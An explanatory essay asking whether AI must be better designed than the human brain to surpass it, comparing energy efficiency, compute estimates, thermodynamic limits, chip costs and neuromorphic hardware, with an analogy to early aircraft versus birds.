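# Must AI be better designed than the human brain to surpass it?

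## What does it mean for a machine to be better designed than a brain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that take thought when people do them, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Researchers often compare these machines with the human brain, which looks far better on power use. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, about the same as a dim light bulb. The largest supercomputer draws more than a million times as much, according to the review *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*.

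Some people conclude from such figures that machines cannot overtake human intelligence until engineers build something better than the brain, unit for unit. Others answer that a worse design can win if there is enough of it, or if it is cheap enough for the results it gives. Much of this disagreement arises because "better designed" does not specify what the machine must do better, or which unit the comparison should use.

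Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions loosely modeled on networks of brain cells and containing a very large number of adjustable values. Training is the one-time process in which a network learns from data. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. Inference is running the trained network to answer a question or do a task. A brain separates the two less cleanly, since it keeps learning while it works. A company can also train a network once and then run many copies of it, whereas each new person has to go through school.

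Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A computer that runs at a million FLOP/s for a minute does 60 million FLOP. The unit can also be used to compare computers with brains, even though brain cells do not multiply decimals. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) investigated how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do.

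Writers on this subject count in orders of magnitude because the numbers span such a wide range. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the million-fold gap between the brain and the supercomputer is six orders of magnitude. In *Will scaling work*, an essay written as a debate between two invented characters, the skeptic worries that people who hear "5 OOMs off" (five orders of magnitude short) take it to mean five times too little, when it means 100,000 times too little.

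### Per unit of what?

Design quality, as the term will be used here, is how much performance a system gets from each unit of a resource. Scale is how much of those resources the system uses in total. In the simplest case performance is the product of the two. Write *q* for design quality and *s* for scale, and a machine outperforms a brain when

*q*(machine) × *s*(machine) > *q*(brain) × *s*(brain).

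A machine that gets a hundredth as much performance from each watt as a brain does therefore needs more than a hundred times the power to surpass it. This is an approximation that assumes doubling the power doubles the performance. If returns diminish, the machine needs even more power, and if they stop before it surpasses the brain, no amount of power will be enough.

Countable resources include energy, data, computation, materials, time and money, and a system may use one efficiently while wasting another. Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for renting computer chips, begins his essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) by distinguishing five measures of efficiency: operations per joule of energy, operations per unit of area or volume, the delay in performing a learned task, the size and number of steps of the circuits for basic operations, and the number of observations needed to learn. He adds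 a sixth, the suitability of the learned algorithms to important tasks, but sets it aside. There is no reason to expect one system to be best on all of these measures, and some trade off against each other. Cannell, for example, attributes the brain's slowness to its energy efficiency.

A statement about design quality is incomplete unless it names a task as well as a resource. One reader of Cannell's later essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) objected that brains are quite inefficient at tasks evolution never selected them for, such as multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers).

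Money differs from the other resources because the amount a task requires depends on prices. Cost-effectiveness is how much useful work a system delivers per dollar at current prices, so it can change even if the machine doesn't. Suppose two machines sort letters equally well and equally fast. To sort 1,000 letters, the thrifty machine uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and $9 worth of hardware. The wasteful machine uses 50 kWh but only $3 worth of hardware.

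| | Thrifty machine | Wasteful machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per batch | 10 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Hardware per batch | $9 | $3 |
| Total cost, electricity at $0.10 per kWh | $10 | $8 |
| Total cost, electricity at $0.15 per kWh | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Total cost, electricity at $0.30 per kWh | $12 | $18 |

The thrifty machine has five times the design quality in energy, whatever the price of electricity, and the wasteful machine has three times the design quality in hardware. We can therefore say which is better designed only if we name a resource. Which machine is cheaper overall depends on the price of electricity. The wasteful machine is cheaper below 15 cents per kWh, and the thrifty one is cheaper above that.

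### The argument over the denominator

Cannell examined the brain's efficiency because he wanted to know how fast machines would improve once they had matched people. If the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency, chipmakers will still have roughly six orders of magnitude to gain after they match it, and machines could pull ahead quickly. He concluded that the brain is already close to those limits, in which case matching it will use up most of the available improvement and later progress should be slower.

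In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, the commenter Vaniver accepted much of this but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. Efficiency, Vaniver wrote, "is a numerator over a denominator". The brain may be as efficient as physics allows per unit of energy and still do badly when measured against a different denominator, and the main value of AI may lie in switching denominators. For example, birds fly further per calorie than aircraft do, but fuel is cheap and travelers care about speed.

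Vaniver named two ways computers differ from brains. The first is that it is easier to give computers more power. The brain evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, so it runs on very little power. Running a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs) at 200 watts and releasing the heat into the room costs almost nothing. The second is that it is easier to give computers more hardware. Installing another GPU is a minor inconvenience, but nobody can install a second brain. Vaniver acknowledged that this somewhat understates what people can do, since they add brains by forming organizations.

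Cannell replied with cost estimates. He had calculated that, if anyone knew how to build a brain-sized model, about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of it on about one megawatt. Each copy would use about one kilowatt, around a hundred times what he takes the brain to use. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 per copy per year. Renting the hardware, with power included, would cost about $5,000 per copy per year at marketplace rates, or closer to $20,000 for the chips that large companies use. On these figures, he saw little or no advantage for AI over people in low-end robotic labor, and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming and research. He also expected the advantage to shrink at first, because demand would push up the price of GPUs until factories could make more.

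Another commenter answered that $2,000 a year is negligible for a machine of that ability, and that energy could hardly be what holds such machines back. Cannell largely agreed about the earliest ones, but maintained that energy is always an engineering constraint and that its share of the cost will grow as chip progress slows.

These are rough estimates for a machine that did not exist when Cannell made them, and the dollar figures should not carry much weight. The comparison is more useful because it separates energy efficiency from price. Cannell's hypothetical machine is a hundred times less energy-efficient than the brain, but he estimates that it might still do a programmer's work for a tenth of the price.

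### Three claims about overtaking the brain

It helps to give separate names to three claims that tend to run together in this debate.

The design claim is that a machine must outperform the brain per unit of resource before it can surpass the brain overall. This follows from the inequality above only if the machine gets no more of the resource than the brain does. A small robot that has to carry its own computer and battery nearly meets that condition, but a data center does not. For most AI, then, the design claim needs a further argument that extra resources are unavailable or useless.

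Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make an argument of the first sort in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They argue that a machine more intelligent than people, but orders of magnitude less energy-efficient, would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialized nations have available. They reason partly that such a machine would have to surpass a large population, since human societies advance through collective effort. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, also starts from the physical reality of computation (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work).

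This position is weaker than the design claim, though readers may easily confuse the two. On this view, a worse design could win with enough energy, but there isn't enough. Whether that is right depends on the size of the efficiency gap and how many brains the machine has to match. Suppose, for illustration, that it has to match a million brains at 20 watts each. With a thousand-fold gap it needs 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors, which would be very expensive but possible. With a million-fold gap it needs 20 terawatts, which is impossible for now because it is several times what all the world's power stations generate. Cannell and one of his critics, who disagreed about much else, both accepted that a billion-fold gap would rule a machine out and that a gap of a hundred or a thousand would not.

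The scale claim is that a worse design can surpass the brain if there is enough of it. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the user habryka argues that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, and that it is hard to see why energy density should then matter much. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo asks us to suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough to transform the world. The human brain would still look as intricate and efficient as it does now, because a brain ten times larger would have been a ruinous burden for an animal. The brain's efficiency is therefore almost no evidence that a machine needs to be as efficient.

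The argument removes an objection to the scale claim, but it does not establish that a network of that size would be enough. Kokotajlo holds that a workable design becomes easier to find as size and training time increase, because more of the possible designs are then good enough. He does not claim that enlarging a failed design will make it work. The scale claim therefore still depends on a workable design and continued returns from scaling, and both are empirical questions.

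The cost claim is that what matters is the cost of the result, whatever mix of design and scale produced it. Another comment under Cannell's 2023 essay applies this to chips, arguing that buyers want computation per dollar and that packing transistors more densely has merely been the best way to supply it so far. Cannell replied that his measures of efficiency are components of intelligence per dollar. He is right that they affect cost, but how much each one matters depends on its share of the total. If energy makes up a tenth of the cost of running a machine, a design that used no energy would cut that cost by only a tenth.

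The same reasoning applies to people. At ten cents per kWh, powering a 20-watt brain for a year would cost less than $18, but hiring a programmer costs far more. The employer pays for the person's time, which is scarce, so the brain's energy efficiency has little effect on the wage.

### What counts as exceeding

Which of these claims is right also depends on what it means to surpass a brain. One meaning is to achieve the best performance, whatever resources that takes. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* who worried about the dangers of AI argued that the absolute level of intelligence mattered, not intelligence per watt, just as nuclear bombs are dangerous although an antimatter bomb would in theory be far more efficient. The same meaning suits any result that somebody needs only once, such as the proof of a theorem. The scale claim is most plausible under this meaning, and the resources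 required matter only when nobody is able or willing to provide them.

In a stricter sense, a machine is better designed than a brain if it gets further than a person on the same problem with the same budget. A system that beats every human expert by using a whole data center might lose to one of them on a budget of $1,000. The winner may also depend on the budget. A machine might do more than a person with $10 but less with $10,000, if its work stops improving with more spending and the person's does not. A comparison at equal cost should therefore state the budget.

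A machine can take over paid work without performing better than a person. It only has to do the job well enough for the customer and cost less. Suppose a human clerk sorts the batch of 1,000 letters for $15. If electricity costs ten cents per kWh, both hypothetical machines undercut the clerk. At 30 cents, the thrifty machine still does, at $12, but the wasteful one costs $18 and would not replace the clerk, even though both machines sort letters as well as before. Conversely, a machine could surpass every human expert in a field and displace none of them, because each of its answers costs more than the expert charges.

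## How efficient is the human brain?

The human brain uses about 20 watts, though some estimates are closer to 10, and the whole body uses about 100. The brain has 80 to 90 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Neurons meet at synapses, where a signal from one cell makes the next more or less likely to send a signal. In the areas that handle thought and memory, a neuron may receive input from about 10,000 others, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. Estimates of the total number of synapses range from 100 trillion to a quadrillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵).

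A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The fastest neurons fire hundreds of times a second, but the average is perhaps between once every ten seconds and once or twice a second. Cannell assumes 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each handle one spike every two seconds. On those assumptions, the brain processes 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, and at 20 watts each event uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules (one joule is one watt for one second). Whether that is a lot depends on the least energy that physics allows for such work.

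### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. In *The physics of forgetting*, Plenio and Vitelli calculate how much heat by considering a box that holds a single molecule and is divided in half by a partition. The molecule stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means bringing the molecule to the left half without knowing where it started. We remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

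A gas of one molecule at temperature *T* in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Halving the volume at constant temperature therefore takes work equal to the integral of *kT*/*V* from half the volume to the full volume:

*W* = *kT* ln 2.

The molecule's temperature has not changed, so its energy is the same as before, and all of this work leaves the box as heat. The same result holds for any other way of storing a bit, because erasure turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

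At body temperature (310 kelvin), the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) measured the heat lost when erasing bits in tiny magnets and found it consistent with the theory. Twenty watts would be enough for about 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or 67 million for each synaptic event. By this measure, the brain looks very wasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has estimated that its efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit.

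Two features of the limit complicate this comparison. It applies to erasing information, whereas copying or moving a bit has no minimum cost in principle. It also assumes that the erasure takes as long as it likes. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives a version for erasure in a finite time *t*, which has the form

heat ≥ *kT* ln 2 + *c*/*t*,

where *c* depends on the device and the temperature. Halving the time doubles the extra heat.

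### Cannell's case that the brain is near the practical limit

Cannell accepts Landauer's formula, but he thinks a useful machine has to use far more energy than the minimum it gives. The three steps of his argument concern reliability, the work a synapse does, and wires.

A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random thermal motion will flip it. Cannell takes the probability of an error to be e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy of the barrier. If *E* is only *kT* ln 2, this probability is one half. At room temperature, the device fails about 2% of the time with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and about once in 10¹⁷ operations with a barrier of 1 eV. Ordinary chips and neurons both discard the energy of a signal after using it, so Cannell counts the whole barrier energy as dissipated. For reliable operation, this is more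 than 50 times Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also allows one to two orders of magnitude for reliability in conventional chips, which are made with CMOS technology.

The second step is that a synapse in effect multiplies the incoming signal by its strength, or weight, rather than only switching on or off. Cannell treats this as an analog multiplication, in which a quantity of charged particles represents a number. Random variation in a count of *N* particles grows roughly as the square root of *N*, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits of precision) takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these per second, which would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

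Finally, Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about one nanometer long and each using enough energy to carry a bit reliably, which comes to roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer. The brain has about 10⁹ meters of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometers, and he assumes that the average stretch carries 10 bits per second. Multiplying these figures gives one watt for the brain's wiring.

Under these assumptions, synapses and wires together need one or two watts, and Cannell takes the brain's actual power use to be 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its kind. In a summary reproduced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he says that the brain makes reasonably good trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy, and that computers are approaching the same frontier.

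### The objections

The prize was for technical scrutiny of these claims, and it drew more than 100 detailed comments in 2023. The most damaging comments were about wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes starts from the standard account of a wire on a chip. The wire carries a bit as a voltage, and changing the voltage charges or discharges the wire, which uses energy in proportion to the voltage squared. Transistors, the switches on a chip, need about 500 millivolts to work reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier, so the wires lose roughly a million times more energy than necessary.

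Byrnes describes several ways to avoid this loss, such as a microscopic voltage converter beside each transistor, but he does not expect them in commercial chips soon. His account also removes a piece of evidence for the tile model. Cannell was impressed that his limit was close to the losses in real chips, but the ordinary formula for charging a wire predicts similar losses at today's voltages without any fundamental limit.

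Another contestant, spxtr, gave coaxial cable as an existing counterexample. A 100-meter cable that receives one watt of signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses less than 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimeter (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is below Cannell's lower bound of about 10.

Cannell replied that he regretted the word "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off, in which a thick cable saves energy but takes up far too much room for a brain or a chip. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but in making it he gave up the claim that thermodynamics sets the limit. By his own later figures, the brain's insulated nerve fibers use about 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometer, a twentieth of what he had assigned to reliable wires. The contest's organizer, who described himself as a layman and had once given a talk supporting Cannell's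 view, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

On reliability, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil objects in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that when a machine erases a bit, it can recover part of the energy it used to hold that bit. The same post puts the minimum for digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers at 0.32 eV, compared with roughly 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog version. Cannell answered that he was describing only conventional, irreversible computers, which include every brain and every commercial AI chip. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, may never be practical. He also conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more often.

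DaemonicSigil then modeled a gentler way to erase a bit in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. The procedure lowers the barrier, slowly raises the energy of the unwanted state so that the particle drifts out of it, and restores the barrier. In the model, the probability of success approaches 1 with an average energy use well below 1 eV. Cannell objected that raising and lowering the barrier must use as much energy as the procedure saves. Mike Frank, a reversible computing specialist whose work Cannell had cited, commented that his own higher figure referred to conventional designs. He wrote that more complicated procedures can in theory come closer to *kT* ln 2, but that they take longer and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them. So reliable erasure with little energy seems physically possible, but nobody has shown that a useful computer could exploit it.

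The remaining dispute is about the synapse. Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be anywhere near the limit when each spike releases around 10,000 signaling molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell membrane, all of which the cell must then pump back. Cannell answered that an analog multiplication with enough precision needs about that many particles. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why such redundancy was necessary. Cannell's figure depends on his choice of 8 bits of precision. The number of particles required quadruples with each extra bit, so at 5 bits, which is closer to some measurements of real synapses, the same formula gives only about 1,000.

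Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted had differing views on the brain's efficiency. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert thinks the brain's energy use is such a burden on an animal that evolution has presumably optimized it heavily (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). Both can be right, because evolution may have done very well with cells, salt water and proteins and still have produced a brain far less efficient than physics allows.

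### How much computation would match a brain?

The brain's efficiency also depends on how much computing it does with its 20 watts. The most thorough attempt to estimate this is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

The mechanistic method estimates how much computation a machine would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The calculation assumes that most of the finer chemistry inside neurons is irrelevant to the tasks or can be approximated with little computation, which some neuroscientists doubt.

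The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales the computer's requirements up to the whole brain. Its accuracy depends on whether the computer does that part's whole job and whether the rest of the brain resembles that part.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a 20-watt brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The physicist Jared Kaplan, whom Open Philanthropy also interviewed, compared this bound to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election, but he still found it useful for countering the view that we have no idea how much the brain computes.

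The communication method compares how much information moves around inside brains and computers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains the motive: a computer must also carry data between its components, which takes time, space and wiring, and a count of arithmetic operations misses this. (TEPS, traversed edges per second, measures how quickly a computer follows links through a network.)

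In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

These numbers describe what a computer would need, though people often misread them as the brain's own speed. A comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes this distinction. A computer may need millions of operations to simulate a spinning coin, even though the coin does no arithmetic. Better software might also do the brain's work in fewer operations than simulating its synapses would take.

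### Brain against chip

With that caution, we can divide Carlsmith's estimates by 20 watts and compare the results with a chip's efficiency. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU launched in 2022, performs up to 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a figure Ho and colleagues also use. It draws up to about 700 watts, which gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| Computation assumed for the brain | FLOP per joule, brain | Comparison with the H100 |
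|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | Chip about 3 times better |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain about 35 times better |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain about 3,500 times better |

Nvidia's later B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 1,000 watts, which changes these ratios by less than a factor of two. Our uncertainty about the brain affects them far more than the choice of chip. If the low end of Carlsmith's range is right, chips already perform more FLOP/s per watt than the brain.

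The ratio is also misleading because the chip's figure is a peak, reached only when the numbers it needs are already stored nearby. Ho and colleagues give typical figures of about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 femtojoules to fetch a single bit from the main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Engineers compensate by having the chip use each number many times after fetching it, for example by answering many users' questions together.

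A synapse avoids the problem because it stores its weight where it uses it. Cannell estimates that a GPU running a single network the size of a brain would have to move about 10¹⁵ bits of weights some three centimeters at every step, using almost 3,000 joules. At 100 steps per second, that is about 300 kilowatts, many thousands of times the power a brain uses. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than weights.

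One H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain's computation, but if the brain's synapses store 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, holding that data would take more than 1,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Cannell's estimate of one kilowatt per copy assumes that all 1,000 copies run together and share the energy used for every memory fetch. The energy gap between brain and chip can therefore be a factor of tens, about a hundred, or many thousands, depending on how many copies share the weights and whether we count memory.

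Chips also have room to improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision, roughly 200 times the efficiency of those available in 2023. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, such chips would be almost 100 times as efficient as the brain, without any reversible computing. If the brain does 10¹⁷, they would be about as efficient as the brain. The estimate is uncertain by orders of magnitude, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain is already close to the limit for conventional machines, unless the brain computes far more than Carlsmith thinks likely.

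### Energy per answer

Counting operations may be the wrong way to compare the brain with a computer. A person takes minutes to multiply two five-digit numbers, and a computer needs a vast number of operations to recognize a face. We can instead compare the energy each uses to do the same task.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed this comparison in February 2026. The Indian Express (2026) reported his complaint that critics compare the energy needed to train an AI model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. Such comparisons do mix training with use. He said that once the model is trained, AI has probably "already caught up on an energy efficiency basis".

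In 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A 20-watt brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, and a 100-watt body in less than 9 seconds.

| Time a person takes to answer | Brain only (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | Median Gemini prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.03 Wh | 0.14 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| 1 minute | 0.33 Wh | 1.7 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
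| 10 minutes | 3.3 Wh | 17 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

A person who knows the capital of France can name it using far less energy than Gemini. But a polite letter to a landlord might take a person ten minutes to write, and Gemini uses about a fourteenth as much energy as the writer's brain would in that time, or a seventieth as much as the whole body. Altman's claim is therefore plausible for many ordinary requests if the two answers are equally good, though Google's figure doesn't measure quality.

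Whether to count the energy used by the brain or the whole body depends on the purpose. The brain's energy use is the right figure for comparing its design with a machine's, but getting work from a person requires feeding the whole body. Handing a task to a machine saves neither amount, because people keep eating, so the machine's electricity adds to the total energy used.

Training is the most obvious omission. A social media post reproduced by The Indian Express put the electricity used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at 50 gigawatt-hours, but it gave no source, so the figure is only an illustration. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day consumes about 17 megawatt-hours of food energy in 20 years, so the training run would have used as much energy as about 3,000 people eat in that time. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise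 describes brains as learning over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems.

But a model can spread that energy over far more answers than a person can. Spreading 50 gigawatt-hours over 200 billion prompts adds 0.25 watt-hours to each, which roughly doubles the energy per answer. A person might spread 17 megawatt-hours over 80,000 hours of working life, which adds about 210 watts to the body's 100. With both additions, the model uses less energy whenever the person needs more than about 6 seconds to answer. If the model answers only 20 billion prompts before its owner replaces it, the break-even time rises to about half a minute. These estimates leave out failed training runs and chip manufacturing for the model, and the energy used by parents and schools for the person.

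Altman also wanted to include the evolution of the 100 billion humans who came before us in the energy it takes to train a person. If we count that energy at all, we should count it for AI too, because AI models learn from what those people wrote and their designers are products of the same evolution.

Hard tasks could change the result. The median prompt is short, but an AI agent that works on a program for hours may call its model thousands of times, often with much more text in each call. In eight hours of work, a brain uses 160 watt-hours and a whole body uses 800. At 0.24 watt-hours per call, Google's figure for a median prompt, an agent would use as much energy as the brain after about 670 calls and as much as the body after about 3,300. If each call used ten times as much energy, it would take about 67 and 330 calls. We can't tell from Google's figure whether a human or an AI agent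 uses less energy on such work.

### Chips modeled on the brain

If moving data makes ordinary chips inefficient, an obvious remedy is to build chips more like brains, known as neuromorphic chips. Most of them keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many communicate in spikes, so parts of the chip with no spikes to send use little power. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* gives Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNcloud's machines as examples.

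Brain-inspired chips save a lot of energy on some tasks and little on others. Intel's researchers reported in 2021 that standard neural networks gained little, if anything, from running on the first Loihi chip, but that networks designed around sparse, precisely timed spikes did certain computations with orders of magnitude less energy than conventional hardware. In results published in 2023, IBM's NorthPole chip processed 25 times as many images per joule in a standard recognition test as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. NorthPole keeps all its memory among its processors but does not use spikes, so the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from shortening the path to memory, and that imitating neurons more closely is not always necessary.

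None of this approaches the brain's efficiency. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, joins 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to provide 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. At that power, it uses about 200,000 times as much power per synapse as a human brain. Intel says the machine can run up to 20 times faster than a brain, but adjusting for that speed would still leave a factor of about 10,000.

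Ordinary AI chips still dominate largely because today's AI suits them. The leading models rely on dense multiplications of large tables of numbers, which GPUs do very well, and a company with many users can serve many of them with each memory fetch, which removes much of the advantage of keeping memory close to the processor. Memory on the processor also takes up a lot of space. NorthPole holds 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, would need more than 2,000 of the chips, whereas seven H100s could hold it. Spiking networks are also harder to train, because the usual method makes small adjustments to smoothly varying signals, and a spike is all or nothing. Programmers have also spent years writing software for GPUs, and factories already make them in large numbers.

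Neuromorphic chips have better prospects where power is scarce and the input rarely changes. In a battery-powered camera pointed at an empty room, for example, the chip can stay almost idle until something moves. A data center that receives questions all day has much less idle time in which to save power.

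## When engineers competed with evolution, did they need the better design?

Engineers have competed with evolution at many tasks besides thinking, and the results give some idea of how good a design must be to be useful. Powered flight is a common example, because aircraft soon flew faster than birds and carried heavier loads, even though they were less energy-efficient.

### Engines and bird muscle

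Kokotajlo argues that engines determined when powered flight arrived. An aircraft has to lift its own engine, so the important measure is the engine's power per kilogram. He thinks flying machines became feasible once engines matched bird muscle on this measure. The remaining problems then took only a few years to solve, even though nobody yet understood how birds soared for long distances or kept their balance.

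Elementary mechanics explains why power per kilogram matters. In level flight, the wings support the aircraft's weight, *mg*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. Drag equals the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, *L*/*D*, which is higher for better wings and a smoother body. Overcoming drag at speed *v* takes power equal to *mgv* divided by *L*/*D*. If the propellers turn a fraction *η* of the engine's power into forward push, then for each kilogram of aircraft the engine must supply

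*P*/*m* = *gv* / (*η* × *L*/*D*).

A craft roughly like the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer might have a mass of 340 kilograms including the pilot, a speed of 13 meters per second, a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 and propellers that are 80% efficient. It would need about 27 watts per kilogram to fly, or 9 kilowatts in all, about what the brothers' engine produced. With ten times the power from an engine of the same weight, the craft could have flown even if its drag had exceeded its weight. This illustrates Kokotajlo's point that extra resources make a workable design easier to find, though he notes that a stronger engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work.

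Kokotajlo formed his view of flight before he had any data. He looked up the Flyer's engine and found that it was close to bird muscle in power per kilogram. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mainly from before 1910. The resulting graph shows engines improving over time, with powered flight arriving at about the point where they match birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

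The data have weaknesses, which he lists himself. Nanjajjar could not find the power or the weight of many engines. Most of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, of which the engine might be half. The figure for birds comes from a single species. An error of a factor of two in any of these would probably not change the graph much. It matters more that the graph contains only one invention. Engines had been improving for a century, so anything else that matured around 1900, such as experience with gliders, would also coincide with parity. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence about AI.

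Samuel Langley's flying machine had an engine with more than four times the power of the Wrights' for a similar weight, but it fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. A good engine was therefore not enough without a good design, although the Wrights succeeded a few days after Langley's second failure, which fits the claim about the decade. Parity with bird muscle was not strictly necessary either. In 1979, a cyclist pedaled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, even though human muscle at peak effort gives about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, by Kokotajlo's estimate. Very light materials and excellent wings made up for the weak engine, but that route took much longer. SUMPAC, one of the first aircraft to take off on its pilot's power alone, did so in 1961, 58 years after the Flyer.

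Power per kilogram is itself a form of design quality, because it measures how efficiently a design uses mass. The Wrights won with a design that roughly matched evolution's on this measure, which mattered because an aircraft has to carry its own mass. Their design wasted fuel, but this was acceptable because fuel was cheap.

### How much energy aircraft use

AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with ten flying machines on two measures. One is the distance covered per unit of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the mass of the whole flyer, including the machine or animal itself. These are some of the results:

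| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 0.10–0.21 |
| P-51 Mustang (fighter) | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Boeing 747-400 (airliner) | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar drone) | 112 | 1,490 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |

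For each kilogram moved, the albatross is 23 to 136 times as energy-efficient as the Wright Flyer, but only 2 to 8 times as efficient as the 747. So the first successful airplane was far less efficient than the best bird, and engineers closed most of the gap afterward.

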